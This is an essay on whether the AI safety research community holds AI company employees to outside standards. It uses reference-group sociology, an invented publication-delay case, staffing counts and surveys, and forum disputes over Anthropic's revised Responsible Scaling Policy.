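# The AI safety research community as an outside reference group for AI company employees

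## What a reference group is, and how to tell whether one is at work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through accident, misuse or behaviour that nobody intended. Much of it happens inside the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies frontier developers or labs. Their safety researchers usually also belong to a wider community concerned with these risks, which includes other researchers, online forums, training programmes, nonprofits and funders.

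That second membership could matter a good deal, because a company sets the rules its staff work under and may have commercial reasons to make them lax. If its researchers also answer to people elsewhere, those people can hold them to an outside standard, meaning a standard of good work or right conduct that comes from someone other than the employer. It is not clear that the AI safety community does this, or that it could do so independently, since AI companies employ many of its members, control much of its access to models and supply some of its money.

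### Where the idea comes from

In sociology, a reference group is a group whose standards a person uses to judge their own conduct or situation, whether or not they belong to it. The social psychologist Herbert Hyman coined the term in 1942, in a study of how people ranked themselves and whom they compared themselves with. In *Reflections on Reference Groups*, Hyman (1960) recalled that nobody could work out whom a person would choose for comparison from that person's place in society. People choose from many possible points of comparison, and over half of Hyman's subjects chose particular individuals. Researchers therefore have to find out what someone's reference groups are rather than assume them.

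At about the same time, Theodore Newcomb was following students at Bennington, a liberal women's college in the United States. Many came from conservative families and grew more liberal during their years there. According to *Reference Groups*, an encyclopedia entry written largely by Hyman, this happened as they came to identify more with the faculty and less with home. Robert Merton and Alice Kitt combined such findings into a general theory in 1950, and two years later Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of reference groups.

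A normative reference group is a source of norms and attitudes, which its members may enforce with praise, criticism or exclusion. A comparative reference group is a standard for comparison, and its members need not know that anyone is using them as one. In the study that prompted Merton and Kitt's essay, whether American soldiers in the Second World War felt deprived or content depended largely on whom they compared themselves with, and much less on the hardship they bore. Similarly, a lab employee who compares the company's safety testing with that of its most careless competitor will think well of it, but may think it a disgrace when comparing it with the nuclear industry's.

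Shibutani (1962), in *Reference Groups and Social Control*, thought these two processes were so different that using one label for both only caused confusion. Shibutani preferred to define a reference group as an audience "before whom a person tries to maintain or enhance his standing". This sense matters most for lab employees, because a group they only compare themselves with may make them uneasy about their company, but it can't hold them to a standard unless they also care about their standing with it.

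An employer has powers that an outside audience lacks, including control over pay, promotion and dismissal. Hyman's entry in *Reference Groups* draws from this the hypothesis that the attitudes a person holds reflect their reference group, while the attitudes they express reflect the group they belong to. Shibutani gives the example of Protestant ministers in Little Rock, Arkansas, during the school integration crisis of 1957. Most of them privately favoured integration, but they could not say so frankly without losing part of their congregations. Because a minister's success in the profession depended on how the church prospered, the outside profession was little help to them. A safety researcher is in a rather similar position if their standing in the field rests on work that only a lab's models make possible.

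### Scientists with two masters

Employed scientists once seemed an obvious example of people with an outside reference group. Their training had taught them that a scientist's job is to advance knowledge, and colleagues throughout the profession rewarded them with recognition, based heavily on published work. A scientist who was well known in the field could also find another job in it. Alvin Gouldner called such people "cosmopolitans" in a 1957 article. The sociology blog post *Another Round of Cosmopolitans* (2017) summarises his definition of cosmopolitans as people with low loyalty to the employing organisation, high commitment to their specialised skills and an "outer reference group orientation", while "locals" are the reverse. In Gouldner's account, an organisation needs both because cosmopolitans supply expertise and locals supply loyalty. Glaser (1963) repeats a contemporary's version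 of the resulting quarrel, in which the scientist asks "How much do we know about this?" and the businessman asks "What is the value of this to the company?"

Later research weakened the case for the divided scientist. Merrick (1975), in *Young Scientists and Their Work*, reported that evidence for a clash between scientific and industrial values had grown sparser as studies accumulated. Sauermann and Stephan (2011), in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, used survey data on more than 5,000 life and physical scientists and found large differences between industry and universities in some respects and close similarities in others. The journal version, *Conflicting Logics*, concludes that the conflict view "tends to overstate differences across sectors".

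Glaser's own result explains part of this. It came from questionnaires that the 332 research staff of a large government medical organisation completed in 1952. The organisation existed to do basic research, so it shared the profession's goal. The scientists keenest to advance knowledge spent more time on their own research, and they did not take that time from their other duties. They wanted contacts and prestige outside the organisation as well as important jobs inside it. Glaser's measures were crude (keen and less keen scientists mostly differed by 10 to 20 percentage points), and the paper offers its conclusions as suggestions. Still, its main conclusion, that a scientist has to choose between employer and profession only where their goals differ, is persuasive.

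When a lab presents safety as its own purpose, a researcher may serve both the company and the AI safety community for years without feeling any strain. Both loyalties then lead to the same behaviour, so an observer can tell which one is guiding the researcher only when the company and the community disagree.

### An invented case

Suppose that Joan, a researcher at a lab, tests a tool for catching AI models that misbehave and finds that it misses a third of the cases she planted. The tool is public, and groups elsewhere rely on it. Joan has a paper ready, but her manager asks her to hold it for four months, until after a model launch, so that the team can work on a repair. Company policy lets the company decide when to publish. Joan's acquaintances outside the company believe that people who depend on a safety tool should hear promptly when it fails. The decision is hard partly because the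 manager's request is not outrageous, since people who find flaws in software often give the maker time to fix them before going public.

A shared vocabulary would affect how Joan saw her situation before she had decided anything. According to Shibutani, each social world has its own way of sorting experience and its own words for the results. Joan would see a scheduling matter if the words that came to mind were "launch timing" and "review queue", but a moral problem if they were "sitting on a negative safety result".

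Joan also has her reputation to consider. People care most about their standing in their own world, and her outside colleagues would think less of her if they learned that she had known and kept quiet. But all they would see is a paper that came out in October when it could have come out in June. Concern for reputation is much better at restraining visible conduct than conduct hidden by a confidentiality agreement. It could also keep her quiet, since being known for leaking would hurt her reputation too.

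Researchers earn that reputation by publishing. As Sauermann and Stephan explain, basic research brings in little money, so its reward is mostly recognition from peers, which requires making the results public. But a company may lose part of the return on commercially valuable results if it discloses them. Until the paper appears, Joan's finding earns her no recognition outside the company. If two of her coauthors work at a university, they can object to the delay, and her manager has no authority over them. If all the authors are employees, the company's refusal is final unless Joan is willing to break her contract.

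The effect of future jobs on Joan depends on which job she wants. She risks less by refusing if she has an offer from a nonprofit. People who hope to join a group also tend to adopt its norms in advance, which Merton called anticipatory socialisation, and the group can require some conformity before it admits them. Joan would lean towards openness if she wanted to work for an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests companies' models), but she would have a reason to look discreet if she wanted to work for a rival lab. People outside the companies who would like a job in one are also drawn towards its norms, so the labs may shape the community's norms as well as being influenced by them.

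Friendship may be the strongest of these influences and is the least predictable. Shibutani notes that soldiers who are close to their comrades will risk death rather than disappoint them. One of Joan's friends outside the company is building on the faulty tool, and dinner with that friend is now uncomfortable. But her other friends may be the people working late on the launch.

Joan could wait in silence, agree to wait but insist on a date in writing, warn the tool's other users privately, publish anyway, or resign. Outsiders would probably hear only about the last two.

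### Four questions

To find out whether the community had any hold on staff in a real dispute, one has to ask:

1. Did the community hold a standard that differed from the employer's?
2. Did staff treat it as binding?
3. Did anyone act on it at a cost?
4. Did those who upheld it depend on the same company?

The best evidence of a differing standard is something that people said or did before the dispute began. One angry forum post is not enough to show that a group holds a standard. Hyman's entry in *Reference Groups* warns that a group's norms may be unspoken or confused, and that a person can conform faithfully to a norm the group does not have. If most safety researchers would think four months a reasonable wait, Joan's conflict comes from her mistaken idea of what the community expects.

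People show that they treat a standard as binding, and don't just approve of it, when they justify themselves by it, apologise for falling short of it or criticise a colleague who ignored it. If Joan appealed to what the tool's users were owed in an argument with her manager, that would be evidence that she treats the standard as binding.

Agreeing with the community is easy, so its influence is clearer when an employee gives something up to follow its standards, such as a job, shares in the company, access to models or a friendship. But the community can also influence a decision without anyone losing anything, as when a manager gives way at the first objection because they know how a delay would look to outsiders.

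Dependence comes in two main forms. Evaluators have funding dependence when they rely on money from a source that gains or loses with the company they are judging. They have access dependence when they rely on models, data or staff time that the company can withdraw. Dependence doesn't make a judgement wrong, but it makes silence hard to interpret, because an evaluator who publishes no criticism may have found nothing to criticise or may be hoping to be invited back.

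### Selection and private conviction

Suppose Joan refuses to wait, and resigns. She has plainly made a sacrifice, but the community may not be the reason, and her resignation letter could read the same either way. She may have cared about openness long before she met any of these people, and chosen both the job and the community for that reason. This is selection, meaning that she already held the standard when she joined the group. Or she may have thought the matter through alone and would have resigned with nobody watching.

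Ruth Hartley's studies of college students in the 1950s found that people are more likely to take up a new reference group when its values already match their own, and Hyman's entry in *Reference Groups* concludes that some of the apparent influence of such groups "may be spurious". Sauermann and Stephan have the same difficulty separating selection from influence among employed scientists. Academics may value freedom more than industry scientists do because people who value it choose universities, or because people who have little of it in industry come to care about it less. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their preferences and career plans. Students who cared more about money leaned towards industry and those who cared more about independence leaned towards universities, which points to selection,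 but a survey taken before the job begins cannot show how the job changes people afterwards.

Conviction can also result from influence. The psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes of influence. In compliance, people go along to win approval or avoid a penalty. In identification, they go along because they value their tie to the group. In internalisation, they adopt the view as their own. Joan's private conviction could be something the community taught her ten years ago.

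Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. The simplest is evidence of when someone came to hold a view. Newcomb tested Bennington students repeatedly, so he could show that they changed, and a lab researcher's old posts or essays can sometimes serve the same purpose. If Joan was arguing for prompt disclosure before she knew anyone in the field, selection looks likely. Private behavior is another clue, because group pressure should weaken where the group cannot see, while conviction should not. If the community changed its mind and its members inside the labs followed, that would also be informative. The strongest evidence would be a researcher who thought the community's rule was mistaken but followed it anyway, at some disadvantage to themselves, because neither selection nor conviction explains that.

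One can also ask people whose opinion they had in mind, as several of the early researchers did, or observe them when there is no dispute, as Ahmed and colleagues did in their ethnography of the community. Accounts given after a public resignation deserve more caution, because people have had time to make them more flattering.

The public record of a dispute seldom contains much of this evidence. It is often enough to show that members of the community upheld a standard against their employer, but not that the community caused them to do so. Even if they all held their views before joining the community, it could still have an influence. Its forums and training programmes might steer people with those views into the labs, and its members might keep one another from giving them up once there.

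## How many safety researchers work for AI companies, and what they believe

The safety researchers whose opinion Joan values can hold her to a different standard only if they work outside AI companies. AI safety is a small field, so some of them probably work for her employer and others probably work for its competitors. Estimates of the share who are company staff range from about a seventh of the field to more than half of its most skilled members. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about whom to count.

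### Counting heads

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed count by employer. It lists 67 organisations that were doing technical AI safety research in September 2025, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90, or 15% of the field. The largest employer was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Together with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, it had slightly more safety staff than the four companies.

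A second, non-technical list covers about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. One reader objected that the analysis counted Google DeepMind but left out the other frontier developers. The objection was fair for the non-technical list, though it doesn't apply to the current technical one, and McAleese agreed to add more companies. The non-technical list now includes 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but still omits Anthropic.

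McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". The company figures cover only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so they miss staff who do this work only some of the time. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher.

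McAleese's count of researchers outside the companies has errors in both directions. Many academics work on safety without calling it that, while someone at a university centre with 25 people on the non-technical list guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The 15% would still be right if McAleese missed insiders and outsiders at the same rate, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

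Olson (2026) made a broader, rough estimate of safety staffing in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and got a very different result. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. The summary lists roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

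That figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's technical count from six months earlier. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired that fast, so the larger number probably includes other kinds of work. As Mentat points out, the column does not define a safety role, and alignment research, policy and policing users are different jobs.

Company employees make up 42% of the total when Olson's 373 are added to McAleese's 514 technical staff outside the companies, and 27% when non-technical outsiders are also included. Neither is a good estimate, because the two counts use different definitions, but they show how much the share depends on the definition. The totals also go out of date quickly. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), nearly half as many as Olson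 counted at all four companies in March.

### Does Anthropic employ most of the best people?

Some members of the community put the companies' share much higher. In a forum argument about Anthropic's influence, one participant said the company employed more than half of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many safety researchers.) Another doubted this, especially if the count included non-technical people. The first replied that they had kept spreadsheets over the years and asked others about the number, and that their best guess was about 55%.

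This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's list. To make up 55% of that field, each of Anthropic's 40 researchers would have to count for about 17 people elsewhere. Nobody in the argument proposed a weighting close to that, so the two counts must also differ in whom they include. Restricting the count to effective altruists removes many academics and civil servants. The weighting is also a matter of opinion, since someone who thinks the field mainly needs good communicators will rank its members differently from someone who thinks it needs engineers.

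Counts of people with a background in AI safety depend heavily on the definition, as a related exchange about METR shows. Someone who hires for METR said that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. A critic went through the staff list and recognised about half the names as people who had been involved in the field for years. The METR employee admitted overstating the point at first but stood by the narrower version. Many of the people the critic named had been students, interns, grantmakers or part-time contractors, so they had long belonged to the community without holding a full-time technical post in it.

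The same METR employee then named, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. The employee said that 21 of the 30 had previously worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The list makes McAleese's figure of 40 for the whole company look low. It also supports the claim that Anthropic employs an unusually large number of the field's veterans, though it doesn't establish the 55% figure.

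### Colleagues and competitors

A count of "lab employees" includes both Joan's colleagues and people at rival labs, whose positions are very different. Her colleagues have the same managers and duty of confidentiality as she does, and probably own stock whose value depends on the same launch. They can argue with her manager, sometimes very effectively, but they can't judge the company from outside. Someone at a rival lab has none of these ties, and may understand her work better than most academics do. Their employer might even benefit from their criticism of hers, though this gives others a reason to discount it.

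But rivals also have interests in common. If the field agreed that a company must disclose a failing safety tool within a month, that rule would also apply to Joan's friend at a rival lab and to the friend's employer. So would any standard that required a lab to delay a model or stop training one, with far more money involved. A rival's staff are therefore most useful as judges when a company has fallen below what its competitors do, and least useful when every company is doing the same thing and the whole industry may be wrong.

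People also move between these companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A rival's job offer let him leave without giving up work on frontier models. Companies can make such moves harder. Fortune also reports that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that kept them from joining a competitor for six to 12 months.

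If 30% of the field works for labs and someone picks three safety researchers at random to review Joan's dispute, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of them works for a lab (1 − 0.7³). The chance would be 39% if the share were McAleese's 15%, and 80% if it were 42%.

If Joan's company employs a third of those lab researchers, or 10% of the field, there is a 27% chance that the panel includes one of her colleagues, and a 39% chance that it includes a competitor's employee but no colleague. Whoever picks the panel could exclude her colleagues and lose only a tenth of the candidates. Excluding everyone from the industry would remove nearly a third, including many of those with direct experience of the largest models. These percentages assume that the panel is chosen at random. In practice, organisers tend to ask people they know, which could make either tie more common.

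### What company researchers work on

If company researchers and outsiders wanted different things, their choice of topics might show it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were on interpretability. Only one was on deliberately building small examples of misbehaving models to study them. None was on controlling a model that its developers do not trust, or on risks from AI systems interacting with one another, although academics and nonprofits were already exploring both.

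These figures are out of date, and they don't directly measure what researchers believe. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may not publish some safety results, for commercial or security reasons. They also explain why some topics suit a company better than others. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. A researcher may have published on it because they thought it was the most important problem in the field, or because it was the easiest one to get staff and computing power for.

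### What they believe

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

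The participants disagreed about how close it was. Most of the frontier company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. One academic said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also tended to say their colleagues shared their views.

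This is roughly what we would expect if each workplace shaped its members' views, but there are at least two other explanations. One is selection, as some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs. Another is that people at the companies might have had better evidence. One former company researcher said that people inside had watched progress first-hand and had seen earlier objections fail. The four former employees had mixed views. If former employees as a group drifted back towards the academics' opinion, that would suggest workplace influence, but four people are too few to tell.

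The sample was not random either. The interviewers invited 182 people and found many of their participants through personal connections and recommendations. More importantly for Joan's case, they compared company researchers with academics in AI generally. The two groups disagreed about what will happen, which doesn't show that they disagree about how a lab should behave. Almost all the participants favoured measures to make the companies more transparent.

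An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), does separate safety researchers from other respondents. It collected answers from 111 AI experts, a tenth of those invited. They rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. But the three groups differed little on whether safety work wastes time, and on average each disagreed that it does. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the survey is weak evidence of what safety staff inside the labs believe.

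Anthropic has surveyed its own employees and compared their answers with the general public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The survey included 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). The gap might have been much smaller if Anthropic had compared its employees with safety researchers at universities and nonprofits.

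No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare safety staff at the labs with safety researchers elsewhere. This is a serious gap that wouldn't be very hard to fill. Someone could, for instance, describe Joan's situation to both groups and ask how long she may reasonably wait.

People's answers can vary with the group they belong to, even when the question is about their own work (METR 2026). Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were producing because of AI tools. Its own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR tentatively suggests that this is because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. They may also have been doing different kinds of work, and the survey used a convenience sample. METR would like to see the survey repeated inside the major AI companies.

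The closest thing to the missing survey dates from spring 2023, when Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of these, 51 replied. Lab employees supported the practices most, with an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people at nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics, although the differences were not statistically significant for any single practice.

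This is some evidence against the idea that lab staff want laxer rules than outsiders do. It isn't strong, because Schuett and colleagues chose experts who worked on safety and governance, and took some of the practices from what labs already did or planned to do. Respondents of all kinds were less supportive of labs scrutinizing one another, which averaged 0.7, than of third-party audits, which averaged 1.8.

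Outsiders also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024, found the field more divided on important questions than people outside it might expect. Asked what mistakes the community had made, some participants said it was too insular, and others said it had helped start a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. Another criticism was that it had pushed for an unhelpful pause in AI development. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several participants criticised. Even so, a lab employee looking to this community for guidance would have had to decide which part of it to listen to.

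## The online forums and the dispute over Anthropic

Safety researchers air many of their disagreements publicly on three linked websites. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a movement of people who try to reason more carefully, and it has become a meeting place for people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot, and the EA Forum serves effective altruists. On all three, people criticise AI companies by name, often in threads where employees of those companies are also posting.

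### How people earn standing there

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong or the EA Forum, although moderators screen newcomers and decide which posts to promote. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from people with many points count for more. They can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a good argument can score well among people who reject its conclusion. Posts that criticise a lab can score highly. One accusing Anthropic of being evasive about its ties to effective altruism reached 283 points on the EA Forum and received 88 comments.

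The Alignment Forum is harder to join. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, would-be members must first gain "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough, so Joan's position at a lab would not get her in. Her manager could not give her standing there or take it away, but could make it hard to earn, because companies control what their staff publish.

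A former OpenAI employee described that control to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. At Anthropic, several senior people write about the company at length, usually with a note that the views are their own. They still don't discuss confidential matters, so an outsider who gets no answer can't tell whether the employee has a good one.

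### The community that Ahmed and colleagues found

In their 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities through which the community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Each activity reinforces the others, and members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

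Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a tech company but keeps reading safety papers on the forums in the evenings. If many lab researchers took that route, the forums, as their reference group, would have had years to influence them before any company did, though selection would also play a part.

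People in a close-knit community can still disagree about how a company should behave. The dispute over Anthropic is a good test of whether this community agrees, because people from the community founded Anthropic, and the company hired many of its members and asked for its trust.

### The case against Anthropic

In late November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, published a long post arguing that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He addressed it mainly to the company's staff and asked them, among other things, to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

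Critics accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of leading early investors and prospective employees to believe that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier forward. In response to earlier complaints, some employees had said that the company never explicitly committed to holding back. Critics also said that Anthropic had promised to act as though alignment might turn out to be extremely hard, but had never explained what evidence would lead it to stop.

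The post also accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation it claimed to want. In 2024 the company opposed provisions of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that would have let the state act against careless developers before a catastrophe. Anthropic said it opposed them because nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Samin argued that a company that took the danger seriously could not want the state to wait for harm before acting.

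Critics also objected to changes in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling catastrophic risks. The 2023 version committed the company to planning for a pause in training. Anthropic dropped that commitment from later versions without mentioning the removal in the list of changes. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company also narrowed its promise to protect its models from theft by its own employees.

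The evidence for these charges varies widely. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but the claims about private lobbying and private promises depend largely on unnamed sources and people's memories. One longtime participant objected that "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison to other labs or to companies in general, and that it was often hard to tell what the author knew from what the author had inferred. The participant also disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares.

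An earlier post argued more broadly that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei and several future co-founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published research showing that larger models trained on more data kept improving. The author argued that this work alerted competitors and brought powerful AI years closer, and that founding a rival company made the race worse. On this view, none of Anthropic's safety research since then could make up for the lost time.

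The author warned readers that the post was not a balanced analysis. Its argument depends on a guess about what OpenAI and its rivals would have done without these people, which nobody can check. One commenter replied that if everyone worried about AI refused to build it, people who worried less would build it instead. An early investor in Anthropic also joined the thread to defend the investment. LessWrong's moderators disagreed about whether to promote the post, and seem to have decided to do so partly because Amodei is a public figure.

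### The revised safety policy

The argument grew much larger on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet those requirements, it would pause training or delay release.

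Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) instead set out the safeguards it would pursue regardless of what its competitors did, and a more ambitious list that it recommended for the whole industry. It promised to publish a safety roadmap and publicly grade its progress on the roadmap's goals, which it did not regard as hard commitments. It also promised to report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

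*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation, and to security measures that no company could yet achieve on its own. Its tests for biological risk had also become ambiguous, since they could no longer show that a model was safe but did not show that it was dangerous either. This made them of little use in persuading governments or rivals to act.

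Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, defended it on LessWrong the same day. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argued that the old rules had been distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was great pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

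Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote the reply that got the most attention. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, and had urged him to hold Anthropic to it. When he doubted that the company could ever protect its models from state-backed hackers, as the higher levels seemed to require, they told him it would pause if it couldn't.

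The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Habryka thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and added that almost nobody was asking Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the previous version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Critics replied that this clause was for emergencies, and that employees had presented the policy as much firmer than that.

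### What employees answered

Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that." He did not accept that changing the policy was dishonourable. He later wrote that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

One example was an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work. Someone had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Hubinger had answered that the conditions were very clear, and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". In 2026 he maintained that he had been describing the policy's conditions, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka and Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. Hubinger's reading of the exchange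 is strained, since the person was asking what Anthropic would do.

Drake Thomas, another employee, went further than either. He thought the new policy was better but felt something like grief for the spirit of the old one. He wrote that many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism." He accepted a share of the blame but thought the critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

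Thomas soon described Anthropic as "committed" to a new kind of risk reporting, and Habryka objected to the word. He argued that if the company would not accept that it had broken a commitment, it should say that it was "intending" to do things. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz rejected it. The wording mattered because outsiders have very little to enforce when a company states an intention instead of making a promise.

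In a reply to the post about accelerationists, an employee who had joined in 2021 said they had written down personal conditions for quitting and had decided not to count their pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. One condition was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it. After version 3.0 of the policy came out, another participant asked whether Anthropic had now met that condition.

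The employee said no, because updating a policy is completely different from violating it. They also thought the new version was a better response to the situation, and gave examples of what would count as a violation, such as retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance. The answer is consistent, but the employee's condition has a weakness, because the employer can change what it requires by rewriting the policy. The part about misleading the public is firmer, and a commenter pressed the employee on it, arguing that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was stronger than it was.

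### Whether Anthropic changed anything

Anthropic did not restore the commitment to pause. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, Amodei and the board had unanimously approved the new policy. By July the company had reached version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has the same main parts as version 3.0.

Critics on the forums had more success in 2024, over what Anthropic's former employees could say. The company had offered some departing staff severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or revealing that they had agreed not to. In July, two months after similar agreements at OpenAI became public, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had them too. A co-founder replied that the practice conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce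 them against anyone raising safety concerns.

The co-founder also said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie, and a former employee confirmed that their own agreement had been explicit. Anthropic said it had already begun to review its contracts, so Habryka's comment may only have sped up the review. Even so, allowing former employees to take part in the argument again was a real concession.

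Staff may also have influenced the company on SB 1047. Samin says that Anthropic softened its opposition to the bill after employees pushed back, and that it behaved better than other AI companies only because of that pressure. The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't show whether those employees had the forums in mind or simply disagreed with their managers.

### Real accountability, or a family quarrel?

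In these threads, an outside audience can seem to be holding a company to account. Critics made specific accusations in public, with the head of LessWrong among the harshest, and employees who could have ignored them wrote long replies. More tellingly, employees had been using the policy to justify themselves to this audience for years. Ruben Bloom, another participant, recalled Anthropic employees citing first the promise not to push the frontier and then the scaling policy as reasons to worry less about their working there.

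The threads can also read like a dispute among people who expect to stay on good terms. Many participants have friends at Anthropic, used to work with people there or would like a job there. The poster who wrote about accelerationists complained that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation close to effective altruism, was still recommending jobs at the company. A commenter replied that it mostly listed jobs related to safety, but Anthropic benefits from those recruits too. In the discussion of version 3.0, one participant was astonished that people could write so much without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would too, by marriage.

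If these ties mostly softened criticism, the forums would probably be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. But a reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that the community was punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than it punished OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety. A reference group would do this if it regarded Anthropic's staff as members and OpenAI's leaders as outsiders. Critics may also criticize Anthropic more because its employees reply, and friendship could mainly affect people who never post.

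Karnofsky described the same problem from the company's side. Anthropic wanted the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no ties to it that could even look like a conflict of interest. He wrote that this would be hard because many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Partly for this reason, the new policy requires outside review only for far more capable models, although Anthropic was already trying out such reviews.

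### Is the community cut off from its critics?

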